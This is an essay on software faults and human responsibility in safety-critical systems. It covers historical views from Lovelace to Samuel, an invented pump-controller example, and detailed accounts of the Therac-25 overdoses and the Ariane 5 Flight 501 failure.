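# Software bugs and human responsibility in safety-critical automation: does software do only what it is told?

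## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Engineers call software safety-critical when it controls machines that can kill people, such as radiotherapy units, airliners, cars and chemical plants. When one of these machines hurts someone, people often respond that a computer does only what it is told, so every software failure must be some person's mistake. This combines a claim about how computers work with a claim about who deserves blame, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

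The technical half of the claim has a blunt modern form, which is that software never fails. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog essay from November 2025, defends this by defining a failure as an event that stops a working part from doing its job. A fan blade snaps, a capacitor bulges, or a cosmic ray changes a bit in a memory chip (the essay counts that as the chip failing, not the program). A design error involves no such event. If a program mishandles some combination of inputs, it would have mishandled the same combination on its first day in service, and the accident only revealed the flaw. On this view, software is all design, so it can contain errors but cannot fail.

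Safety engineers make much the same distinction using older terms. A *random hardware failure* happens when a physical part stops working, or a stored bit changes, at an unpredictable time. A *systematic failure* results from a mistake in specification, design or code, and recurs whenever the same conditions arise.

The difference matters in practice, as Entropic Thoughts illustrates with an invented database. Each year its computer has a 6 per cent chance of failing, its power supply 1 per cent and its network connection 9 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance that the database software fills the disk with log entries. These add up to 20 per cent. The usual remedy is to run a second copy in another building. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But both copies run the same program and may well receive the same commands. If the logging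 flaw always affects both at once, then by the same rough arithmetic the chance of losing both is 4 per cent plus 0.16 × 0.16, or about 6.6 per cent, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 4 per cent. It is better to find out what triggers the flaw and remove it.

The slogan is sound advice to engineers, but it is shakier as a statement about telling and obeying, because the word "designed" changes meaning along the way. A capacitor fails when it stops doing what its makers wanted. A program that does something its makers never wanted has still, according to the essay, done exactly what they designed it to do; the unwanted behaviour is an "emergent feature", arising from the interaction of components. "Designed" refers to a purpose for the capacitor, but to whatever the finished code does for the program. If the design is the finished code, no program could ever depart from its design,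 and the claim is true by definition. This objection doesn't affect the contrast between sudden events and standing flaws, but the phrase "what we told it to do" still needs clarifying, starting with who "we" are.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

The claim is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it ..." She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and was not discussing accidents or fault.

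Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". People who repeat the sentence tend to add the word, which turns a statement of what the engine can do into a limit on what it can do. Turing's direct reply was that machines often surprised him, because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect or had calculated in a hurry. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise anyone are assuming that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every line of a program without knowing what the lines will do together, so the program can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result the programmer did not foresee.

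Turing also separated two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" are mechanical or electrical faults that make the machine behave differently from how it was designed. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the output, as when a machine types a false sentence. Philosophical discussions tend to ignore errors of functioning and so deal with abstract machines, which by definition cannot commit them. Turing accepted that machines never make mistakes in that sense, but an abstract machine can still commit an error of conclusion, such as typing "0 = 1" repeatedly. *Software Never Fails* makes a claim about this abstract machine, so somebody still has to deal with errors of conclusion.

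Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wanted people to abandon the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited checkers programs that reviewed past games to adjust how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener conceded that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late to prevent damage.

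A second worry in the same article applies even to machines that do not learn. Wiener wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Such a factory runs as programmed, but the purpose programmed into it is only "a colorful imitation" of the owner's purpose.

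Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He attributes its apparent intentions to the programmer, either directly or as "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. He says nothing comes out of the machine that has not gone in, except in "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", which is a rather large exception for a safety engineer. Samuel held this position for decades. In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings" and endorsed Wiener's older view that the machine's dangers were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

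Samuel and Wiener do not seem to have disagreed about any fact about the checkers program. Samuel wrote the learning rule but not the moves. If the rule produces a move that its author could not have found, Samuel counts the move as something the programmer put in indirectly, and Wiener counts it as new. No experiment would settle which of them is right. They need not disagree about the bottle factory, since a badly chosen goal is a human failing if anything is. But Samuel does not say which human failed, or whether that person could have known better. This gap is widest for what engineers now call a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Turing had already remarked that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

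### Four readings of "it did what it was told"

To say who told a computer what, one needs names for the stages between a wish and a running machine. *Intended behaviour* is what the people who commission, build or use a system want it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *specification* is the written statement of what the system must do, and each single item in it is a *requirement*. The *implementation* is the program code whose job is to satisfy the specification. "It did what it was told" can then mean any of these:

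1. The processor executed its instructions.
2. The code matches the specification.
3. The specification matches what people meant.
4. Some person is therefore to blame.

The four statements in this list are separate claims, though people move from the first to the last as if they were one. A processor can execute its instructions perfectly while any of the other three statements is false.

The Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327 million spacecraft, burned up in 1999. One software module used pounds of force while the rest of the spacecraft used newtons, so calculations treated impulse figures in pound-seconds as newton-seconds, an error of a factor of about 4.4. The processors did the arithmetic correctly, but according to Entropic Thoughts, the module's code went against the project's documentation. This was a *bug*, a flaw in the code or its design that makes software behave in a way its makers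 did not intend.

Code can also meet its specification without doing what people want from it. In 2017 intruders took the data of 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. The company had software that scanned its network for suspicious traffic, but the software let traffic through unmonitored when its encryption keys expired. Entropic Thoughts interprets this as a deliberate choice, since halting all traffic whenever a key expires is expensive. If so, the code met its requirement even though it didn't catch the intruders, as the people relying on it wanted it to.

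Tracing a failure to people does not establish that any of them deserves blame. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after an operator turned on a software feature, not knowing that the same switch activated old code on one server. Whoever had left the old code there did not touch the switch. Entropic Thoughts insists that "we" put every bug in the software, but refuses to assign blame. The essay argues that human decisions depend on training and environment, and that human error is a symptom of a system that needs redesign. It offers this as a working rule for engineers and expressly not as philosophy, so it doesn't show that nobody is ever culpable, but it does show that a person can hold the technical claim in its strongest form and reject the moral one.

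Even the statement about the processor has exceptions, as Samuel conceded when he mentioned malfunctioning. Philosophers dispute whether a program itself can malfunction, a question that comes up again in the Airbus A320 recall of 2025.

Engineers have separate checks for the two middle statements. *Verification* checks that the implementation matches the specification. *Validation* checks that the specification and the finished system serve the intended purpose. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, thinks most of the danger comes from problems that verification cannot detect. In a passage quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", and that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. egdaylight finds the same concern in Brian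 Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper "The Limits of Correctness". Leveson's point about proof seems right. Her "virtually all" depends partly on how errors are classified, because nearly any coding error can be described as a missing requirement that the program never behave that way. Whether that description helps explain what went wrong depends on the accident.

### A pump that floods a stairwell

An invented example shows how many places a mistake can go unnoticed. A water tank at the top of a block of flats is 300 centimetres deep. A pump fills it, and a small computer, the controller, reads the water level every five minutes and switches the pump on or off. While the pump runs, the level rises 15 centimetres between readings. Last summer the tank ran dry, so the owner hires a firm to build a better controller. The firm is the *developer*, the person or company that designs and builds the system.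 The caretaker who will run it is the *operator*.

The firm's engineer writes a specification with one requirement, that the controller shall keep the water above 80 centimetres. To leave a margin, the programmer writes code that starts the pump whenever a reading is 100 centimetres or less. The code never stops the pump, because the specification doesn't require it to. On the first night the tank overflows into the stairwell. The controller has still met its specification, because the water stayed above 80 centimetres the whole time.

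Everyone wanted a dry stairwell, but nobody wrote that down. It was the engineer's job to draw out such wishes, with the owner's help, and turn them into requirements. They would have found nothing wrong during verification, but would have discovered the missing requirement during validation, for instance by running the pump for a little over an hour while the owner watched.

The trouble can start earlier, with what the owner wants. Suppose the owner worries about fire and insists that the pump stop only at 290 centimetres. At a reading of 289 the pump keeps running, and by the next reading the water would be at 304, above the rim. Even if the engineer records this wish exactly and the programmer implements it exactly, water still spills into the stairwell. The owner wants both the 290-centimetre stopping level and a dry stairwell, and the equipment cannot deliver them together. Choosing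 between them is up to the owner, but only the engineer is likely to notice the conflict.

Now suppose the owner settles for a sensible requirement, that the pump must stop when the level is 250 centimetres or above. The programmer writes code that stops it only when the level *equals* 250. A tester fills the tank to exactly 100 and starts the controller. The readings rise in steps of 15, so the tenth is 250, the pump stops, and the test passes. In service, the pump happens to start from 97. The readings reach 247, then 262, and the pump never stops. This is a bug, and it is a systematic failure because it will happen again whenever the readings skip 250. The programmer wrote the comparison, and the tester chose the trial runs. The processor carried out the comparison correctly, since neither 247 nor 262 equals 250.

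The programmer corrects the line. Some months later the relay, the electrical switch through which the controller drives the pump, welds itself shut, and the pump keeps running after the controller signals it to stop. This is a random hardware failure. Engineers try to anticipate such failures by asking how each part of a system could fail, a procedure called Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. Gresham College gives the trivial example of a valve that may stick open or shut, and notes that most such analyses rely on intuition and judgement. A hardware fault can also be less visible. The controller stores the number 250 in binary, and if the bit worth 256 flips from 0 to 1, the stopping level becomes 506 centimetres, far above the top of the tank. The processor still executes its instructions correctly, but with a number that no person chose. The developer did not make the relay or the memory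 chip, but did decide how much protection to build around them.

In the final case, every part works correctly. The caretaker replaces the worn-out pump with one four times as powerful, so the level now climbs 60 centimetres between readings. A reading of 245 leaves the pump on, and five minutes later there is water on the stairs, although nobody has changed the controller. The five-minute interval was safe only with a slow pump, and the engineer never wrote that assumption down. The operator is responsible for checking a change of equipment, but can only check it against conditions that the developer has stated.

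A cheap float switch at 280 centimetres that cut the pump's power through a separate circuit, whatever the controller commanded, would have prevented all of these floods. Such a switch is an *interlock*, a device or check that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action. Whoever decided to do without one contributed to each flood, along with whoever made the particular mistake, so "some person's mistake" is usually wrong at least in implying that only one person was involved. A developer might also have had to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For this controller, the stated use would have had to include the strength of the pump.

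### Causing, owing, deserving blame and paying

"Who was responsible for the flood?" can be a question about causes, duties, blame or law, and a different person may be responsible in each sense. In the case of the new pump, the caretaker caused the flood in the ordinary sense that it would not have happened if the old pump had stayed. The engineer also caused it, by leaving the assumption unwritten, and so did the controller, since a thing can cause harm without understanding or choosing anything.

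A duty is something a person was supposed to do. The developer plausibly had a duty to state the conditions under which the controller is safe, and the caretaker may have had a duty to consult the manual before changing equipment. People can cause harm without breaching any duty, as the caretaker did if the manual allows any pump that fits the pipe. They can also breach a duty without causing harm, as when an inspector skips a visit that would have found nothing.

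A person who breaches a duty is blameworthy only if they knew or should have known of the danger and had a real chance to act differently. An engineer whose employer allowed one afternoon for the whole specification has a partial excuse, and some of the blame may shift to the manager who set the schedule.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and a claimant often has to show carelessness. *Strict liability* requires no such proof, so a manufacturer can owe money for a flood even if no reasonable person would blame it. Conversely, a programmer may deserve blame for a careless comparison but personally pay nothing, because the employer pays. *Accountability* is the duty to explain what happened and to accept blame, sanction or repair where due. The firm that built the controller owes the residents an explanation the morning after the flood, even before anyone knows whether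 the firm did anything wrong.

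## Therac-25: coding errors in a radiotherapy machine, 1985 to 1987

In the early 1980s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state corporation, began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. AECL installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three died from the effects.

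Nobody held an official inquiry into the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and government files. They note that the case is unusual because it involved coding errors, while most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements. If every software failure is some person's mistake, that should be easiest to show here, because someone wrote the wrong code and the machine executed it.

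### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 treated patients with a beam of accelerated electrons in two ways. For tumours near the surface, scanning magnets spread the beam to a safe strength before it struck the patient. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a metal target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evened these out. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as the electron mode. If the machine produced that current without the target and flattener in the beam's path, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

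A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam. In its third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would land. The beam was not supposed to come on in this position, so there was no ion chamber to measure the dose. Three small switches signalled the turntable's position to the computer.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company called CGR. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience. They could run without it, and they kept the industry's usual hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of those interlocks, relying on software to do the checking. Leveson and Turner say other companies were making the same choice, because they trusted software more or thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense.

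One person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years in assembly language, where each line corresponds to roughly one processor instruction. He started from the Therac-6 program, begun in 1972, and the finished code also contained routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about those routines until after the accidents.

### How "software does not fail" entered the calculation

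In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a method that starts from a disaster, such as an overdose, and works backwards through the events that could produce it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent events if all of them must happen together, and roughly adds them if any one is enough. AECL assigned a probability of 10^-11 (one in 100 billion) to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10^-9 (four in a billion) to "Computer selects wrong mode", but its report did not justify either number.

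The analysis listed its assumptions that testing had reduced programming errors, that programs do not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying, and that computer errors in execution are caused by faulty components or random disturbances, such as alpha particles or electromagnetic noise. It left out any programming errors that remained after testing.

The analysts were right to assume that software does not wear out, which is what Entropic Thoughts means by saying that software never fails. But they then counted only random breakdowns. A coding error does not break at a particular moment, so it added nothing to the total. The assumption thus helped produce a tiny probability that the computer would select the wrong mode, which is a claim about what the whole machine will do to a patient. Huff and Brown (2004), in *Integrating Ethics Into a Computing Curriculum*, suggest that the numbers came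 from the likely rate of electrical noise or from breakdown records for the PDP-11, the minicomputer inside the machine. Either source would describe only the computer's hardware.

The software was very reliable. It worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety, according to Leveson (1995) in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*. Three decades later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) agrees that a software design "doesn't fail" in the way hardware does, but complains that engineers still take this as a reason to remove hardware protection.

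After the accidents, AECL produced a second analysis that gave every kind of software event the same failure rate, 10^-4 per hour. If the 1983 figures were also hourly rates, the estimated chance of the wrong energy had risen by a factor of ten million. Leveson and Turner compare the new figure to using a single failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. Leveson would rather have no such numbers. She wrote in 2017 that in every software accident she had studied, somebody had used a probability estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes probabilities of future events. The navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none certified under it.

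### Six overdoses and what AECL told the hospitals

The first overdose came on 3 June 1985 at the Kennestone cancer centre in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman was having electron treatment near her collarbone after breast cancer surgery when she felt a "red-hot sensation". She told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician said that was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and an ordinary treatment is about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads over the whole body kills half the people who receive it. The patient lost her breast and the use of her arm.

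Three days after Still asked AECL whether the machine could emit an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers replied that it could not. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based on interviews with the physicists, reports that AECL also called Still to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. The patient sued that autumn, and AECL received official notice of the suit in November. It later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the accident before March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

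On 26 July 1985 a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for treatment of cervical cancer. After five seconds the machine stopped, displayed an error message and "no dose", and paused. Operators were used to such pauses and cleared them by pressing P for "proceed". This operator pressed it four times before the machine locked. The woman had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, and the autopsy found that, had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

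AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. They suspected one of the turntable switches, improved the switch system, and told hospitals that safety had risen by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but told the FDA that they could not be firm about the cause. Leveson guesses in *Medical Devices* that the factor came from multiplying probabilities. If a switch fails once in 100,000 times, and the new design is dangerous only when something else fails too, the calculated risk falls 100,000-fold. If the switch was not the cause, this calculation does not show how safe the machine was. AECL's letter asking American hospitals to check the equipment by eye did not mention that a patient had been injured.

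In December 1985 a woman at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment on a machine with the improved switches. The staff had little reason to suspect the machine, so they x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, it replied that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident and been served with the Georgia lawsuit. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claim about five orders of magnitude had helped convince the staff.

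The fourth patient was a man at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electrons and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so she pressed P to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not know that the man had felt a violent shock and was getting up from the table. The beam struck him again, and he died five months later. Simulations done afterwards put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, on a spot about a centimetre across.

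AECL sent engineers, who ran tests for a day without producing Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff also told him that they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested an electric shock as the cause, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not seem able to give one. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The patient died within three weeks.

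This time the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. She and Hager repeated the entries until they could produce the malfunction, and found that it depended on editing the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. On 15 April AECL wrote to all its customers, telling them to take the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger.

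The sixth overdose happened at Yakima on 17 January 1987, while AECL and the FDA were still negotiating over repairs. A man due to receive 86 rads got an estimated 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications from the overdose, though he also had terminal cancer. AECL's engineers again found the hardware working perfectly. After a week they looked at the software and found a second bug.

### The Tyler bug

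The Therac-25's program consisted of several tasks that ran concurrently and communicated by reading and writing the same places in memory. A *race condition* is a flaw that makes the result depend on which task gets there first. At Tyler, Leveson and Turner explain, it worked like this:

1. The operator types "x" by mistake, fills in the rest of the form and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and sets a flag meaning that data entry is complete.
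2. The data-entry task reads one of the two bytes, looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts setting the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. While the magnets are being set, the program runs a short delay routine several times. The routine looks for edits only if a second flag is set, and it clears that flag on its first run. It therefore misses any edit that comes later.
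4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are up. The screen shows "e". Another task reads the other byte and turns the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry task finishes with the magnets, finds the completion flag still set and hands over to the next stage. It never looks at the mode again.

The machine then fired an X-ray current with the turntable set for electrons. The software did not compare the two settings. The concentrated beam overwhelmed the ion chambers, so the screen showed an underdose, and the operator responded as she normally did to one.

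The operator had told the machine to use electrons before she turned on the beam, but part of the program was still acting on her earlier entry. Every instruction had run correctly. It is harder to say whether the code matched its specification, because an FDA reviewer found an "apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". If nobody wrote down that a correction must reach every task, the code violated no written requirement. But it did something its makers plainly never intended, which is enough to call it a bug.

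The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the Therac-20 there, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The problem would then disappear for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he traced it to the students' unusual ways of editing the form. On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitoring the electron beam kept the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong.

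According to Huff and Brown, AECL's analysts assumed the software had no design problems because the earlier machines had run for years without detectable errors. That record partly reflected how well the interlocks worked. AECL kept the software, removed much of that protection, and treated the old safety record as though it still applied.

### The Yakima bug

At Yakima, the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. While the machine prepared for a treatment, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times until everything was ready, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each run. If Class3 was not zero, a second task checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong. If Class3 was zero, the task skipped the check.

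Leveson and Turner point out that Class3 was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255. On every 256th run of Set-Up Test, it went from 255 back to zero and the program skipped the check. The machine started its tasks every tenth of a second, so if Set-Up Test ran each time, the check was missing for about a tenth of a second in every 26 seconds. The operator gave the command in one of those moments, and the machine fired at full energy into the mirror, with neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place.

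AECL repaired this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on every run instead of adding one to it. Ed Miller of the FDA thought the same bug had probably caused the Hamilton accident, which would mean the switch improvements had fixed the wrong thing. Leveson and Turner also think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident, but they say nobody can determine which errors caused the first three overdoses.

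### Who answered

The programmer left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one of the suits tried to take his deposition, but the parties settled first. None of the AECL employees the lawyers questioned could describe his education or experience. Leveson and Turner learned nothing about his background, and Rose could not find out who he was.

AECL and the hospitals settled all of the patients' and families' lawsuits out of court. Bill Bird, who represented the Georgia patient, told Rose that AECL settled once he gave notice that he would question its staff under oath. The settlements may have dealt with liability, but they also stopped the questioning in which AECL would have had to explain itself. When Rose asked for an explanation in 1994, AECL replied in a statement that it had reacted quickly to accidents "during the 1986 to 1988 time-frame", although three of the six accidents had happened in 1985.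 AECL also said that Leveson and Turner's article was inaccurate in places, but declined to say what the errors were. It had some reason to question Leveson's account, because she had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits.

Operators had little chance of catching the fault. The Tyler operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. The manual didn't explain the malfunction codes, and a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Leveson and Turner call the user interface a side issue. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), in *Computer* magazine, recounts the view of a medical physicist who gives it more weight, listing the obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently alongside the bugs. The interface mattered for at least the first Tyler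 patient, whom the beam struck a second time only because the operator could resume treatment with one key. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau had told AECL to make the machine lock itself after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three.

The FDA did the most to hold AECL accountable. It had allowed the Therac-25 onto the market without full approval because the machine was considered substantially equivalent to an existing product. It heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986, and demanded a plan to correct it. In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, it declared the machine defective again and told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. According to Huff and Brown, the FDA could recommend a recall but not order one. The final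 plan, of July 1987, added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, as well as an independent sensor for the turntable. AECL had received requests for such a sensor since the Hamilton accident, including one from the Canadian regulator in November 1985.

Leveson and Turner do not think it is enough to identify the programmer at fault. They argue that the label "human error" explains very little because investigators can apply it to nearly every factor in an accident. Even a worn-out part can count, since somebody could have designed a backup. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later used the case to discuss how blame becomes hard to assign when there are many contributors.

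### What a programmer of the time could have known

Huff and Brown call it anachronistic to blame AECL's programmers for mishandling race conditions, given how poorly people understood them in the 1970s. Software solutions existed, including one devised by a colleague of the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra named Dekker, but even Dijkstra, who described it in 1965, found it "a tremendous mystification". Common operating systems did not offer simpler tools until years later. Some processors had an instruction that read and changed a shared variable in a single step, so that no other task could interfere, but the PDP-11 had no instruction designed for this. University courses dealt mainly with theory, so a programmer in 1972 might never have met the problem.

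They make a similar point about the Yakima counter. Adding one to a variable to mark it as "true" was standard practice among assembly programmers because it saved a little processing time, and using a single byte saved memory. A two-byte counter would still have rolled over, but 256 times less often. But Rose quotes a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto who warned undergraduates about incrementing numbers as a matter of course, though that was in 1994, several years after the accidents.

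The chapter is more guarded than its summary. By its account, the history "hardly" exonerates the programmers, who had written their own operating-system routines for the Therac-25 and so had a responsibility to know about such problems. They had probably also heard that IBM's time-sharing system and another large project, Multics, were late partly because synchronising tasks was so difficult.

The dates weaken the defence further. Ignorance in 1972 might excuse the Therac-6, but that machine produced only X-rays, and the Tyler bug needed two modes. AECL did not have a finished Therac-25 to sell until late 1982. CGR's employees had adapted the Therac-20 software for two modes, and AECL borrowed routines from it to handle electrons. The programmer whom the lawyers wanted to question may therefore have inherited the faulty lines from somebody at CGR in France. Nobody has established whose mistake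 it was, even in this case, where people can point to the bug in the code.

The repairs did not require advanced theory either. For Tyler, AECL moved the step that cleared a flag and added a variable showing whether the cursor had left the command line. For Yakima, it replaced an addition with a constant. Such repairs look obvious only once someone has found the bug, and Huff and Brown are right that race conditions are among the hardest bugs to find. But a second programmer reading the code might have noticed that the delay routine stopped looking for edits after its first run. AECL gave the job to one programmer and tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine. He may deserve some blame for the errors, but his managers deserve more because they relied on his code alone.

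Most of the other precautions required no knowledge of race conditions. AECL could have kept the Therac-20's protective circuits, included programming errors in the 1983 analysis, investigated Still's call, and told each hospital about the earlier injuries. Huff and Brown agree that the state of the art does not excuse the company for these failings. Some customers took their own precautions. A clinic in Vancouver added an interlock that AECL called redundant. Before treating anyone with its Therac-25, Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto fitted a monitor that measured each pulse of the beam.

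AECL later put this kind of monitor on all the machines. At Yakima, the physicist David Judd and an AECL representative then tried to cause an accident, firing the beam into a block of plastic. According to Rose, they disconnected the other safety devices one by one, reactivated the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software, but the monitor still shut the machine down.

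## Ariane 5: software that met the wrong specification

On 4 June 1996 Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket for launching satellites, took off on its first flight from Kourou in French Guiana. It flew normally for about half a minute, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. Leveson and Turner thought computer-related accidents usually came from faulty requirements, and the Ariane 5 failure fits that pattern more closely than the Therac-25 accidents do.

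This time, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent board of inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board had the flight data and both of the rocket's guidance units, which searchers recovered from the swamp and savanna where the wreckage fell. Six weeks after the launch, the board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to a single line of arithmetic.

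### The last 40 seconds

The guidance units, called inertial reference systems, used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate the rocket's orientation and motion. The main computer used data from one unit to steer the engine nozzles, while the other unit ran at the same time as a backup. The two units had identical hardware and software, and the software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned each unit before launch, by finding the direction of gravity and then north. It assumed that the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless after lift-off. But it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Arianes, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, keeping the alignment function running let the launch team restart the countdown without repeating the normal alignment, which took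 45 minutes or more. This had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function in the backup unit tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it, and the unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer could not switch to the backup because it had already stopped. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air tore the boosters from the main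 stage, and the self-destruct system went off as designed.

### A number too large for 16 bits

The number was the horizontal bias, or BH, an indicator of alignment precision that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which has an enormous range, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can form 2^16, or 65,536, patterns. Half of them stand for negative numbers, so the format runs from −32,768 to 32,767. When BH exceeded that range, Ariane's processor detected the overflow and raised an *exception*, a signal that interrupts a program when the processor cannot complete an operation. The Therac-25's one-byte counter, by contrast, had silently rolled over to zero when it passed its limit.

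Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The board published no values for BH, but its timings allow a rough calculation. If BH rose steadily from lift-off and passed the limit of 32,767 after 30 seconds, it grew by about 1,092 per second. At a fifth of that rate, BH on Ariane 4 would have reached only about 8,700 by the time the alignment function switched off at 40 seconds, little more than a quarter of the limit. The real growth was surely less even, but the margin on Ariane 4 was wide.

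### Why the conversion had no protection

The developers had looked for this kind of error by examining every operation that could raise an exception, and they found seven variables that might overflow. Protecting a conversion takes extra instructions, and the project wanted to keep the load on the unit's computer below 80 per cent, so the developers protected only four of the variables. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

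They were right about BH on Ariane 4. But the board found that nobody had fully worked out what values BH could take if the alignment function kept running after lift-off, so the reasoning behind the choice was perhaps less sound than the result. The choice was also hard for an outside reviewer to notice, because no justification for it appeared directly in the source code.

The analysis needed repeating for Ariane 5's trajectory, but the project partners agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals, which the board believed would have exposed the failure. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed it, but they used software models in place of the real units. The project team had planned to include the real units but decided against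 it in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

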